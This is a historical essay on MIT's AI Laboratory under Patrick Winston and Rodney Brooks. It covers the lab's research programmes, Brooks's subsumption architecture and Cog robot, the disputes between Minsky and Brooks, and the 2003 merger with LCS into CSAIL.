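Winston's survey for AI Magazine in the summer of 1983, *AI Research at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*, gives the best picture of the laboratory in the middle of his term. The laboratory had 120 members: 58 graduate students, 45 research and support staff, 12 faculty and 5 academic staff. Winston gave no budget, but he listed DARPA first among the funders, followed by the research offices of the Navy and the Air Force, the National Science Foundation, a private foundation and two companies, Martin Marietta and Digital Equipment. The laboratory had spread its risk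 somewhat by going from three funders in 1971 to seven, but Forbus remembers that it ran on DARPA money, which suggests that the other grants were much smaller.

### What the laboratory worked on

Winston wrote in the survey that the laboratory's primary goal was to understand how to make computers exhibit intelligence. He called making computers more useful and understanding human intelligence "corollary goals". Much of the research concerned vision and robotics. Horn later described the overall plan as perception at one end, robot arms at the other, and between them "a thinking machine, some sort of logic box".

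Horn's own work shows how far vision had come since the blocks and pyramids of the early 1970s. A camera measures one number at each point in an image, the brightness, but it takes two numbers to describe how the surface is tilted there, one for each direction of slope. Horn wrote an equation relating brightness to tilt, but one equation can't determine two unknowns, and in general infinitely many surfaces could produce the same shading. His colleague Anna Bruss showed that in some cases silhouettes, edges or symmetry were enough to determine the surface. William Silver took several pictures of an object under different lighting, which gave him more than one equation for each point. Philippe Brou was using this kind of information to identify an object and work out which way it was facing.

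Other researchers worked on what a robot should do with such information. Michael Brady and his group wanted a robot to pick one part out of a bin of similar parts, and had a program that used an object's outline to choose where to grasp it. Haruhiko Asada had designed an arm without gears, which made it fast and accurate. Rodney Brooks, who would succeed Winston as director, was working on planning. He had found an efficient way for a robot to steer around objects of certain shapes, and had proposed a method for checking in advance whether a plan would still work if the robot put things down slightly out of place.

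Randall Davis and Howard Shrobe were building a program to find faults in digital electronics. Expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, usually relied on a large collection of observed associations between symptoms and faults. Davis and Shrobe instead gave their program a detailed model of how the device was built and what each part did, so that it could reason about how the device might fail. This was an advance on other expert systems, but the task was much smaller than the one Minsky and Papert had set. They had expected a machine that could repair circuit boards by about 1976, which also involved seeing the board and replacing the faulty part.

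Work on common sense also continued. Forbus, now a graduate student, was writing programs that reasoned about boiling, flowing and breaking without exact numbers, much as people do. Work on human education had gone. Horn, Marr and colleagues still listed it among the laboratory's main interests in the first volume of AI Magazine, in 1980, but Winston's survey three years later had no section on education and did not mention Papert.

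Charles Rich and Richard Waters had meanwhile decided that fully automatic programming was very far off, and were building an assistant for human programmers instead. They had noticed that experts rely on a large stock of standard methods, and Rich had written down several hundred of these in a form a computer could use. With an ordinary editor, a programmer might have to alter the text in many places to make one logical change. Waters's editor kept track of how the standard methods fitted together and could often make the change with one command. Minsky was more hopeful that year, and wrote that an industry of programs that write programs would "soon emerge".

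### The companies

By 1983 some people were leaving the laboratory for industry. Minsky complained of "raids from greedy industries" that offered students more than the head of a department earned. He dreaded the day when students would start hiding papers from their friends because an employer owned the ideas.

The best-known case involved the Lisp machine, a computer the laboratory had designed and built to run the LISP language. Around 1980 its makers decided to sell it but could not agree on how. According to *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* (2009), by Symbolics founder Daniel Weinreb, Richard Greenblatt, the leading programmer of Minsky's day, wanted to run the business himself, but the others doubted that he could. So they set up two rival companies, Greenblatt's LMI and Symbolics.

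Richard Stallman, a programmer who had joined the laboratory in 1971, wrote that Symbolics hired away all the hackers and left the laboratory helpless. Weinreb denied this and called the idea that Symbolics set out to destroy LMI "pure fantasy". Both men had a stake in the dispute. Winston's 1983 survey helps a little because he wrote it without reference to their quarrel. He counted nearly two dozen Lisp machines at the laboratory and named Greenblatt and Tom Knight among those working there, so the laboratory as a whole had clearly not been wiped out. But Stallman was mourning a particular group of programmers who kept the shared systems running, and a count of research staff can't show what happened to them.

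Winston apparently chose to bargain with Symbolics. The company could pay its first employees but had no equipment for them, so he reportedly let them keep working at the laboratory on its machines. In return, the laboratory could use all of the company's software internally for free. If so, this was a practical response to a problem he could hardly have prevented, since he could not match the salaries.

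Winston also helped found a company, Ascent Technology, in 1986. It made software that schedules staff and equipment, mainly for airports and airlines. In 1992 Marc Raibert, another member of the laboratory, founded Boston Dynamics, which makes robots. In the abstract of *The Thinking Machine*, a talk he gave as director, Winston mentioned a system that was saving $100,000 a day in jet fuel at a large American airport. He admitted that some of the field's early predictions now seemed premature, but said that AI had begun "inconspicuously" to help people do work they couldn't do alone.

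### The briefing of September 1997

Winston gave up the directorship at the end of June 1997. Three months later he opened a two-day briefing at MIT for about 300 managers and strategists from industry. MIT News reported his prediction that the great breakthroughs in AI were "still ahead of us". He suggested thinking of AI as a hundred-year enterprise that had begun in 1950 and was nearing its halfway point, the stage molecular biology had reached when Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA. "We're waiting for the DNA equivalent in artificial intelligence," he said, and he thought it might come from studying what language, vision and movement contribute to human intelligence.

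Minsky and Papert would probably have been wary of this. They had called the hope of a single principle behind intelligence a chimera, whereas Mark Finlayson, a later student of Winston's, remembered him as always looking for principles and for the next powerful idea. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since biologists still had to study organisms part by part after the structure of DNA was discovered. Winston also wasn't certain that people would succeed. Forbus recalled that Winston had once raised an abandoned raccoon and remarked that it seemed unlikely to be smart enough to think of making an artificial raccoon. People are smart enough to think of building an artificial mind, but they may not be smart enough to do it.

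Winston was right that much lay ahead. But over the next twenty years, the dominant approach became statistical learning from huge numbers of examples, which he had always contrasted with the way people learn.

Winston also thought "making people smarter" was a better aim for AI than replacing experts with programs. Companies in the 1980s had hoped to save money that way, but "we finally realized that nobody cares" about that, he said. He borrowed the technology writer Esther Dyson's comparison that AI would matter commercially when it was embedded in other products like raisins in raisin bread. One of the laboratory's examples was Eric Grimson's "X-ray vision" system for surgeons, already in use at a Boston hospital.

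Winston did not make this principle up for the potential sponsors at the briefing, though it was convenient to tell them. Rich and Waters had been working by it for well over a decade. Brooks, by then the director, called it "mine and Patrick's maxim" at the same briefing, but acknowledged an exception. The robots he was building to hunt for land mines would replace people, but only "people who might get blown up".

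## Brooks: intelligence from perception and action, and Minsky's objections

Brooks also explained his own research at the September 1997 briefing. According to MIT News, he said that evolution had spent most of its time on perception and motor action, and that "if we get those down, the rest will follow".

Animals have been sensing and moving for more than half a billion years, while language is at most a few million years old. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could cross rough ground and avoid predators than it took to add speech and reasoning, so perception and movement were probably harder to develop. Speech and reasoning probably also reuse much of what evolved earlier. Brooks thought that researchers who start with reasoning are likely to go wrong because they have to guess what the senses would supply to it. They tend to base these guesses on introspection, which is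 an unreliable guide to how a mind works.

In the early 1980s, as a young researcher under Winston, Brooks worked on programs that planned a robot's movements in advance, an approach he later opposed.

### A robot built in layers

At the time, most builders of mobile robots divided the work into stages. One program interpreted the sensor data, another turned the results into a model of the world, a third made a plan, and others carried it out and drove the motors. The robot couldn't move until every stage existed. The best-known early example, Shakey, worked in bare rooms with large colored blocks and dark baseboards. The baseboards helped its vision program find where the walls met the floor.

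These robots were also very slow. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks recalled that the few mobile robots of the early 1980s would sense their surroundings, compute for 15 minutes on a mainframe, move a couple of feet and start again. This could only work if nothing else moved, because the robot's plan would be out of date if somebody walked through the room while it was being computed.

Brooks divided the problem by behavior instead. He called his design the subsumption architecture and described it in a September 1985 AI Lab memo, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. The robot, later known as Allen, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with two cameras and a ring of twelve sonar sensors that measured distance by timing echoes. Brooks planned to give it one complete behavior, debug it thoroughly, and then add the next without altering what already worked.

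The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything. One small program turns the sonar readings into a rough map centered on the robot, and another stops the motors if something is straight ahead. A third treats every detected object as if it were pushing the robot away. The push falls off with the fifth power of distance, so an object twice as far away pushes one thirty-second as hard. If the combined push is strong enough, the robot moves in that direction. It therefore stops short of a wall and retreats from a person who walks toward it, although nothing in it represents a wall or a person.

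The next layer makes the robot wander. It picks a new direction about every ten seconds, combines it with the pushes that the bottom layer has already calculated, and sends the result to the motors. This command replaces the bottom layer's command to move away, which is what Brooks meant by one layer subsuming another. But the bottom layer keeps running and can still stop the robot.

The exploring layer was meant to choose a distant place that looked reachable and head for it. It replaces the wandering layer's random directions with directions toward the goal, and the wandering layer still adjusts the course to avoid obstacles. The robot estimates its progress from the turning of its wheels. To take control at the start, the exploring layer has to block parts of the lower layers, so for about two seconds the robot can't dodge anything that approaches it.

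No part of the system represents the whole room or controls the whole robot. If an upper layer doesn't respond in time, the lower layers still do something sensible. Brooks described a set of agents "each busy with their own solipsist world". Minsky similarly described a mind made of many parts, each mindless by itself, though the parts that interested him did very different work.

The 1985 memo offered little evidence about real robots. The robot existed, but its communications links weren't ready, so Brooks tested the design on a simulated robot whose turns and movements could be off by up to 5 percent. The simulated robot wandered without hitting anything. The vision programs for exploring weren't finished either, so Brooks gave it two destinations himself. It reached both approximately, then went back to wandering. When a journal published the design in 1986, Brooks reported that it had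 controlled a real robot in the laboratory and in computer rooms.

Brooks later said that the robot avoided people on the first day he switched it on, using a tiny onboard processor. According to his own memo, he had planned to do most of the computing on Lisp machines elsewhere in the building, connected by radio, so either he changed the design before that day or he simplified the story. His comparison with the older robots was also a little unfair, because they were slow partly because they were working out how to reach a particular place, while his was only wandering. But he had shown that a robot could deal with moving people without first building a detailed model of the room, at a time when most roboticists were putting off the problem of moving objects.

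The first reaction was disbelief. When Brooks presented the work in France, two leading roboticists in the audience wondered why this young man was throwing away his career, they later told him. Biologists thought his approach was obvious. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, credited him with setting off "a firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots.

By the late 1990s, robot builders commonly used something like Brooks's layers for fast reactions and put a conventional planning program on top. He said the Mars Pathfinder mission used his approach at the bottom level. He disliked the compromise and thought people kept the planner only because they knew how to deal with it. Yet his original list had eight levels of competence, and the upper ones included building maps, making plans and reasoning about how objects behave. He had always expected robots to do such things eventually,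 but he wanted to build these abilities up from the lower layers instead of adding a ready-made reasoner.

### From insects to a humanoid

Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and became a full professor in 1993. Much of his reputation came from robotic insects that used the subsumption architecture to scramble over rough ground. In 1990 he and two former students, Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, founded a company that later became iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He became associate director of the AI Lab in July 1993 and succeeded Winston as director four years later. MIT News reported that Howard Shrobe, who had been at the laboratory since the 1970s, took over as associate director.

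A month after Brooks became associate director, he and his colleague Stein proposed a much more ambitious project in *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993). They hoped to understand human cognition by building it in a robot with vision, hearing and skillful hands. The robot would learn to "think" by starting from its bodily experiences and taking on more and more abstract tasks.

The robot was called Cog. According to *AI Lab Faculty* (Romano and Torrance, 1998), a guide for new graduate students, it had a torso, two arms, a pair of moving camera eyes and a computer with up to 239 processors. It learned to reach by watching where its arm went, and it coordinated its eyes and head to keep a steady view while looking around a room. Brooks's group was also building a pet robot to study how machines could have something like emotions and how people would react to them.

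The guide describes Cog as a way to combine the separate fields of AI in one working system. Minsky and Papert had wanted much the same from their circuit-board machine, although it was supposed to understand spoken-style instructions about diodes, while Cog was learning to point its arm. Brooks hoped to go further. MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot* reported that he told visiting reporters his ultimate goal was to build Commander Data, the humanlike android in *Star Trek*, but admitted that it "probably won't happen in my lifetime".

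### What the rest of the laboratory did

Brooks described the laboratory's aims more broadly than his own. In 2002 he wrote that its intellectual goal was to understand how the human mind works, and that vision, robotics and language were the keys. He acknowledged that this made it more biased toward those subjects than many other AI laboratories. He also wanted researchers to work on theory and applications at the same time, and to test even theoretical ideas by building something.

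The laboratory also studied language, which his remark about evolution doesn't mention. Boris Katz's START system, on the web since December 1993, had answered hundreds of thousands of questions typed in ordinary English. Randall Davis was working on a program that would watch an engineer sketch a design and listen to the explanation. Tomaso Poggio and Paul Viola were studying how machines could learn from data, including learning to recognize objects in pictures.

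Only four of the 27 people in Romano and Torrance's guide describe work on robots. Some of the others belonged to LCS, but Brooks's own program was clearly a small part of the research around him. This is better evidence of the research he inherited than of his choices as director, because the guide came out only about a year after he took over and parts of it come from reports that Winston had edited.

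Winston's entry shows that he had moved some way toward Brooks's position. He no longer wanted to treat vision, language and movement as channels that carry information to and from an intelligent core, and thought intelligence might reside in them. Unlike Brooks, he included language from the start.

Eric Grimson's work on surgery was one of the laboratory's most practical projects. His group wrote programs that identified the types of tissue in medical scans and built a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy. They then lined up the model with the patient and tracked the surgeon's instruments, so the surgeon could see where the instruments were relative to structures beneath the surface.

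In the Intelligent Room, people could talk to a computer and point at things instead of using a keyboard. Cameras and microphones followed them, and a gesture at the wall could bring up a relevant web page. Brooks had some of this technology in his own office. In April 2002 a reporter watched as he needed several attempts to switch on the lights by talking to his computer (*Lord of the Robots*, MIT Technology Review, 2002).

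The room contributed to Project Oxygen, a joint effort with LCS to make computing available everywhere and as unobtrusive as possible. gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection* credits the idea to Brooks and to Michael Dertouzos and Anant Agarwal, the director and associate director of LCS. The researchers were designing a handheld device that would recognize whoever picked it up, and rooms that could respond separately to several people. Investors included Nokia, Philips and Delta Electronics.

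Corporate money mattered to Brooks because he wanted the laboratory to depend less on the military. When he became director, the Defense Department provided 95 percent of the research funding, which he thought was too much "from any perspective". By 2002 he had reduced that share to about 65 percent. None of his predecessors seems to have changed the laboratory's funding so deliberately. The 95 percent figure also suggests that Winston's 1983 list of seven funders made the laboratory look more independent than it was. But companies have their own interests, and Brooks acknowledged that Oxygen's sponsors had different ideas about what they wanted from it.

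### Minsky's criticisms of 1993 and 2003

Minsky made his best-known insult to the laboratory in May 1993, when he told the science writer John Horgan, "I don't consider this to be a serious research institution at the moment." Winston was still director, and Brooks became associate director two months later.

In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised profile from his book *The End of Science*, Horgan (2026) reports Minsky's complaint that AI researchers in general suffered from "physics envy" and wanted to reduce the brain to simple formulas. Minsky said they worked on smaller and smaller specialties and were not open to doing things differently. He thought a mind gets by because it has many methods and can switch when one fails, but he couldn't get this across to them.

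Minsky's remark about the laboratory deserves little weight. A former associate of his had warned Horgan about his "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised Horgan not to use one unless Minsky said it three times. Soon after dismissing the laboratory, Minsky was wandering around it, telling stories about chess programs and fighting a mock duel with pliers against someone in the lounge.

Ten years later Minsky criticized AI research publicly, and by then Brooks was the director. *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped* (Davies, 2005) quotes Minsky from a report in Wired: "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s." Davies, who worked in AI and called Minsky his hero, took the main complaint to be that the field had stopped trying to reach human-level intelligence, and common-sense reasoning in particular. Davies felt slammed by the criticism but largely agreed with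 it.

Minsky was especially scornful of the work on autonomous robots, according to Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005). People could connect this criticism to Brooks without Minsky naming him, because Brooks was the leading figure in that field and ran the laboratory Minsky had founded. Techdirt's comment *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (May 13, 2003) noted that the researchers he seemed to be criticizing said they were a bit insulted, although nobody was very surprised.

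The practical disagreement between Minsky and Brooks was about simulation. A sheet of discussion questions for an MIT course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, summarizes both positions. Minsky thought building real robots was a tremendous waste of time because researchers could learn most or all of the same things from simulations. Brooks distrusted simulated worlds because their builders included whatever seemed important to them on introspection.

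Minsky was right that hardware takes up a lot of a student's time, and Brooks himself first tested the subsumption architecture in simulation. But Brooks deliberately made the simulated wheels inaccurate and the simulated sonar unreliable, and warned that anything less would lead to "incorrect control algorithms". A programmer has to know how real sensors fail to simulate those failures, and somebody has to find that out with a real robot.

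Oren Etzioni suggested a way around the problem in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. He accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but pointed out that an operating system or a database is also a real environment. A program that works in one has to cope with conditions its author didn't invent, and experiments on it are cheap and easy to repeat. This answers Brooks's worry about invented worlds, but not his argument that intelligence comes from perception and movement.

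### What should come first?

A month before the Wired report, Bob Hearn gave a talk at MIT about combining the two men's ideas. In *Putting Minsky and Brooks Together*, Hearn (2003) said that Brooks wanted to get rid of the "cognition box" while "that is all Minsky cares about". Hearn also thought that both men were pursuing human-level intelligence and that much of the rest of AI wasn't.

Minsky and Brooks may have been closer in their views than either made it sound. Minsky told Horgan that a machine based on a correct theory of the mind would "start as a baby and grow up by seeing movies and playing with things". Three months later Brooks and Stein announced a robot that was supposed to learn by building on its bodily experiences. Both men expected a successful machine to develop somewhat as a child does. But Minsky thought researchers first had to understand how a mind represents and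 uses common-sense knowledge, while Brooks thought they first had to understand how a body perceives and acts.

The evolutionary argument gives Brooks some support, but I don't think it establishes his conclusion. Many kinds of animals evolved good eyes and legs, but only one evolved full human language. If the rest of intelligence followed easily from perception and movement, we might expect language to have evolved more often. Language may have evolved quickly in our ancestors because of a rare combination of conditions, in which case a robot with excellent eyes and hands could still be a long way from talking.

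Brooks's own experience is also mixed evidence. In 2002 he said that no vision system could look at a table and pick out a cell phone, a small clock and a piece of sushi, and that he didn't think anyone had a clue how to make one. He said it would take "an Einstein-or three". A few years later, he told Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, that robots had become good at navigation over the previous 20 years but that none manipulated their environment. He hoped for robots with the object recognition of a toddler and the dexterity of a six-year-old. He was right that perception and manipulation were hard, but because they were, he never got to test whether the rest of intelligence would follow from them.

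Much of the later progress came from an approach that neither man had emphasized. Within about a dozen years of Brooks's remark, programs trained on huge numbers of labeled pictures could name everyday objects in photographs very well. Their method was closer to the statistical learning that Poggio and Viola were studying in the same building than to Cog or to Minsky's work on common sense.

Today's strongest AI systems have developed in almost the opposite order from the one Brooks recommended. Trained largely on text, they learned to reason and use language well without having a body.

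This counts heavily against Brooks's claim about what has to come first, though not against his claim that perception and movement are hard. A defender could add that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models gained the results of perception and action without repeating them. Minsky was right that researchers could make great progress on reasoning without building robots. But he expected them to do it by working out explicitly what common sense consists of, whereas the models learned most of their common sense from examples.

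### The merger of 2003

On May 28, 2003, about two weeks after Techdirt's comment on Minsky's speech, Thomas Magnanti, MIT's dean of engineering, announced that the AI Lab would merge with LCS (MIT News, *MIT's computer science, AI labs merge*). Brooks would direct the new laboratory, with Victor Zue, the director of LCS, as co-director.

CSAIL's history, in a copy on LittleSis, gives two reasons for the merger. The laboratories were collaborating more, and MIT was putting up a large building, the Stata Center, for all its work on computing and information. The obvious example of collaboration was Project Oxygen, which Brooks had helped to start and direct. He therefore did much to make the merger sensible, whether or not he proposed it. Size may also have been attractive. MIT News' *LCS and AI Lab to merge* noted that the combined laboratory would do more research than any other at MIT.

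The merger was friendly, and it undid the separation that Minsky had wanted in 1970. On June 23 the staff celebrated with a birthday cake for the fortieth anniversary of Project MAC. According to MIT CSAIL's *LCS and AI Labs Merge*, Brooks cut the cake with Robert Fano, who had been Project MAC's director when the AI Group joined.

Robotics was a modest part of the new laboratory. While Brooks was its director, 12 of its 92 faculty members worked on robots, according to AFCEA. Brooks stepped down in 2007 and Zue replaced him. Xconomy's *Brooks Steps Down as CSAIL Head, Dives Back into Science* reported that Brooks joked about a "scientific mid-life crisis", moved into a room full of robots and graduate students, and said he was going to burn his fingers with a soldering iron again. Minsky had long thought that a director should be able to go back to research.

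Minsky seems to have regretted that the AI researchers and the computer scientists came together. In Web of Stories' *How computers developed at MIT*, recorded in January 2011, he recalled their old rivalry and said that the two communities had "merged to a large extent, maybe for better and maybe for worse", adding, "I think for worse but that's another story." He didn't mention 2003 or CSAIL, and he may have been thinking of a slower change in which AI became more like the rest of computer science.

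His explanation in the next recording, *The conflict between AI research and computer science*, fits either reading. He compared the AI researchers to people who read and write science fiction, and the computer scientists to business people who have to show a profit. The AI researchers could drop a problem that wasn't working and try another, while the computer scientists had to solve particular problems and train students for a profession. Minsky worried about who would pay for ideas that might take 20 or 30 years to mature, when nobody could yet be sure they were important.
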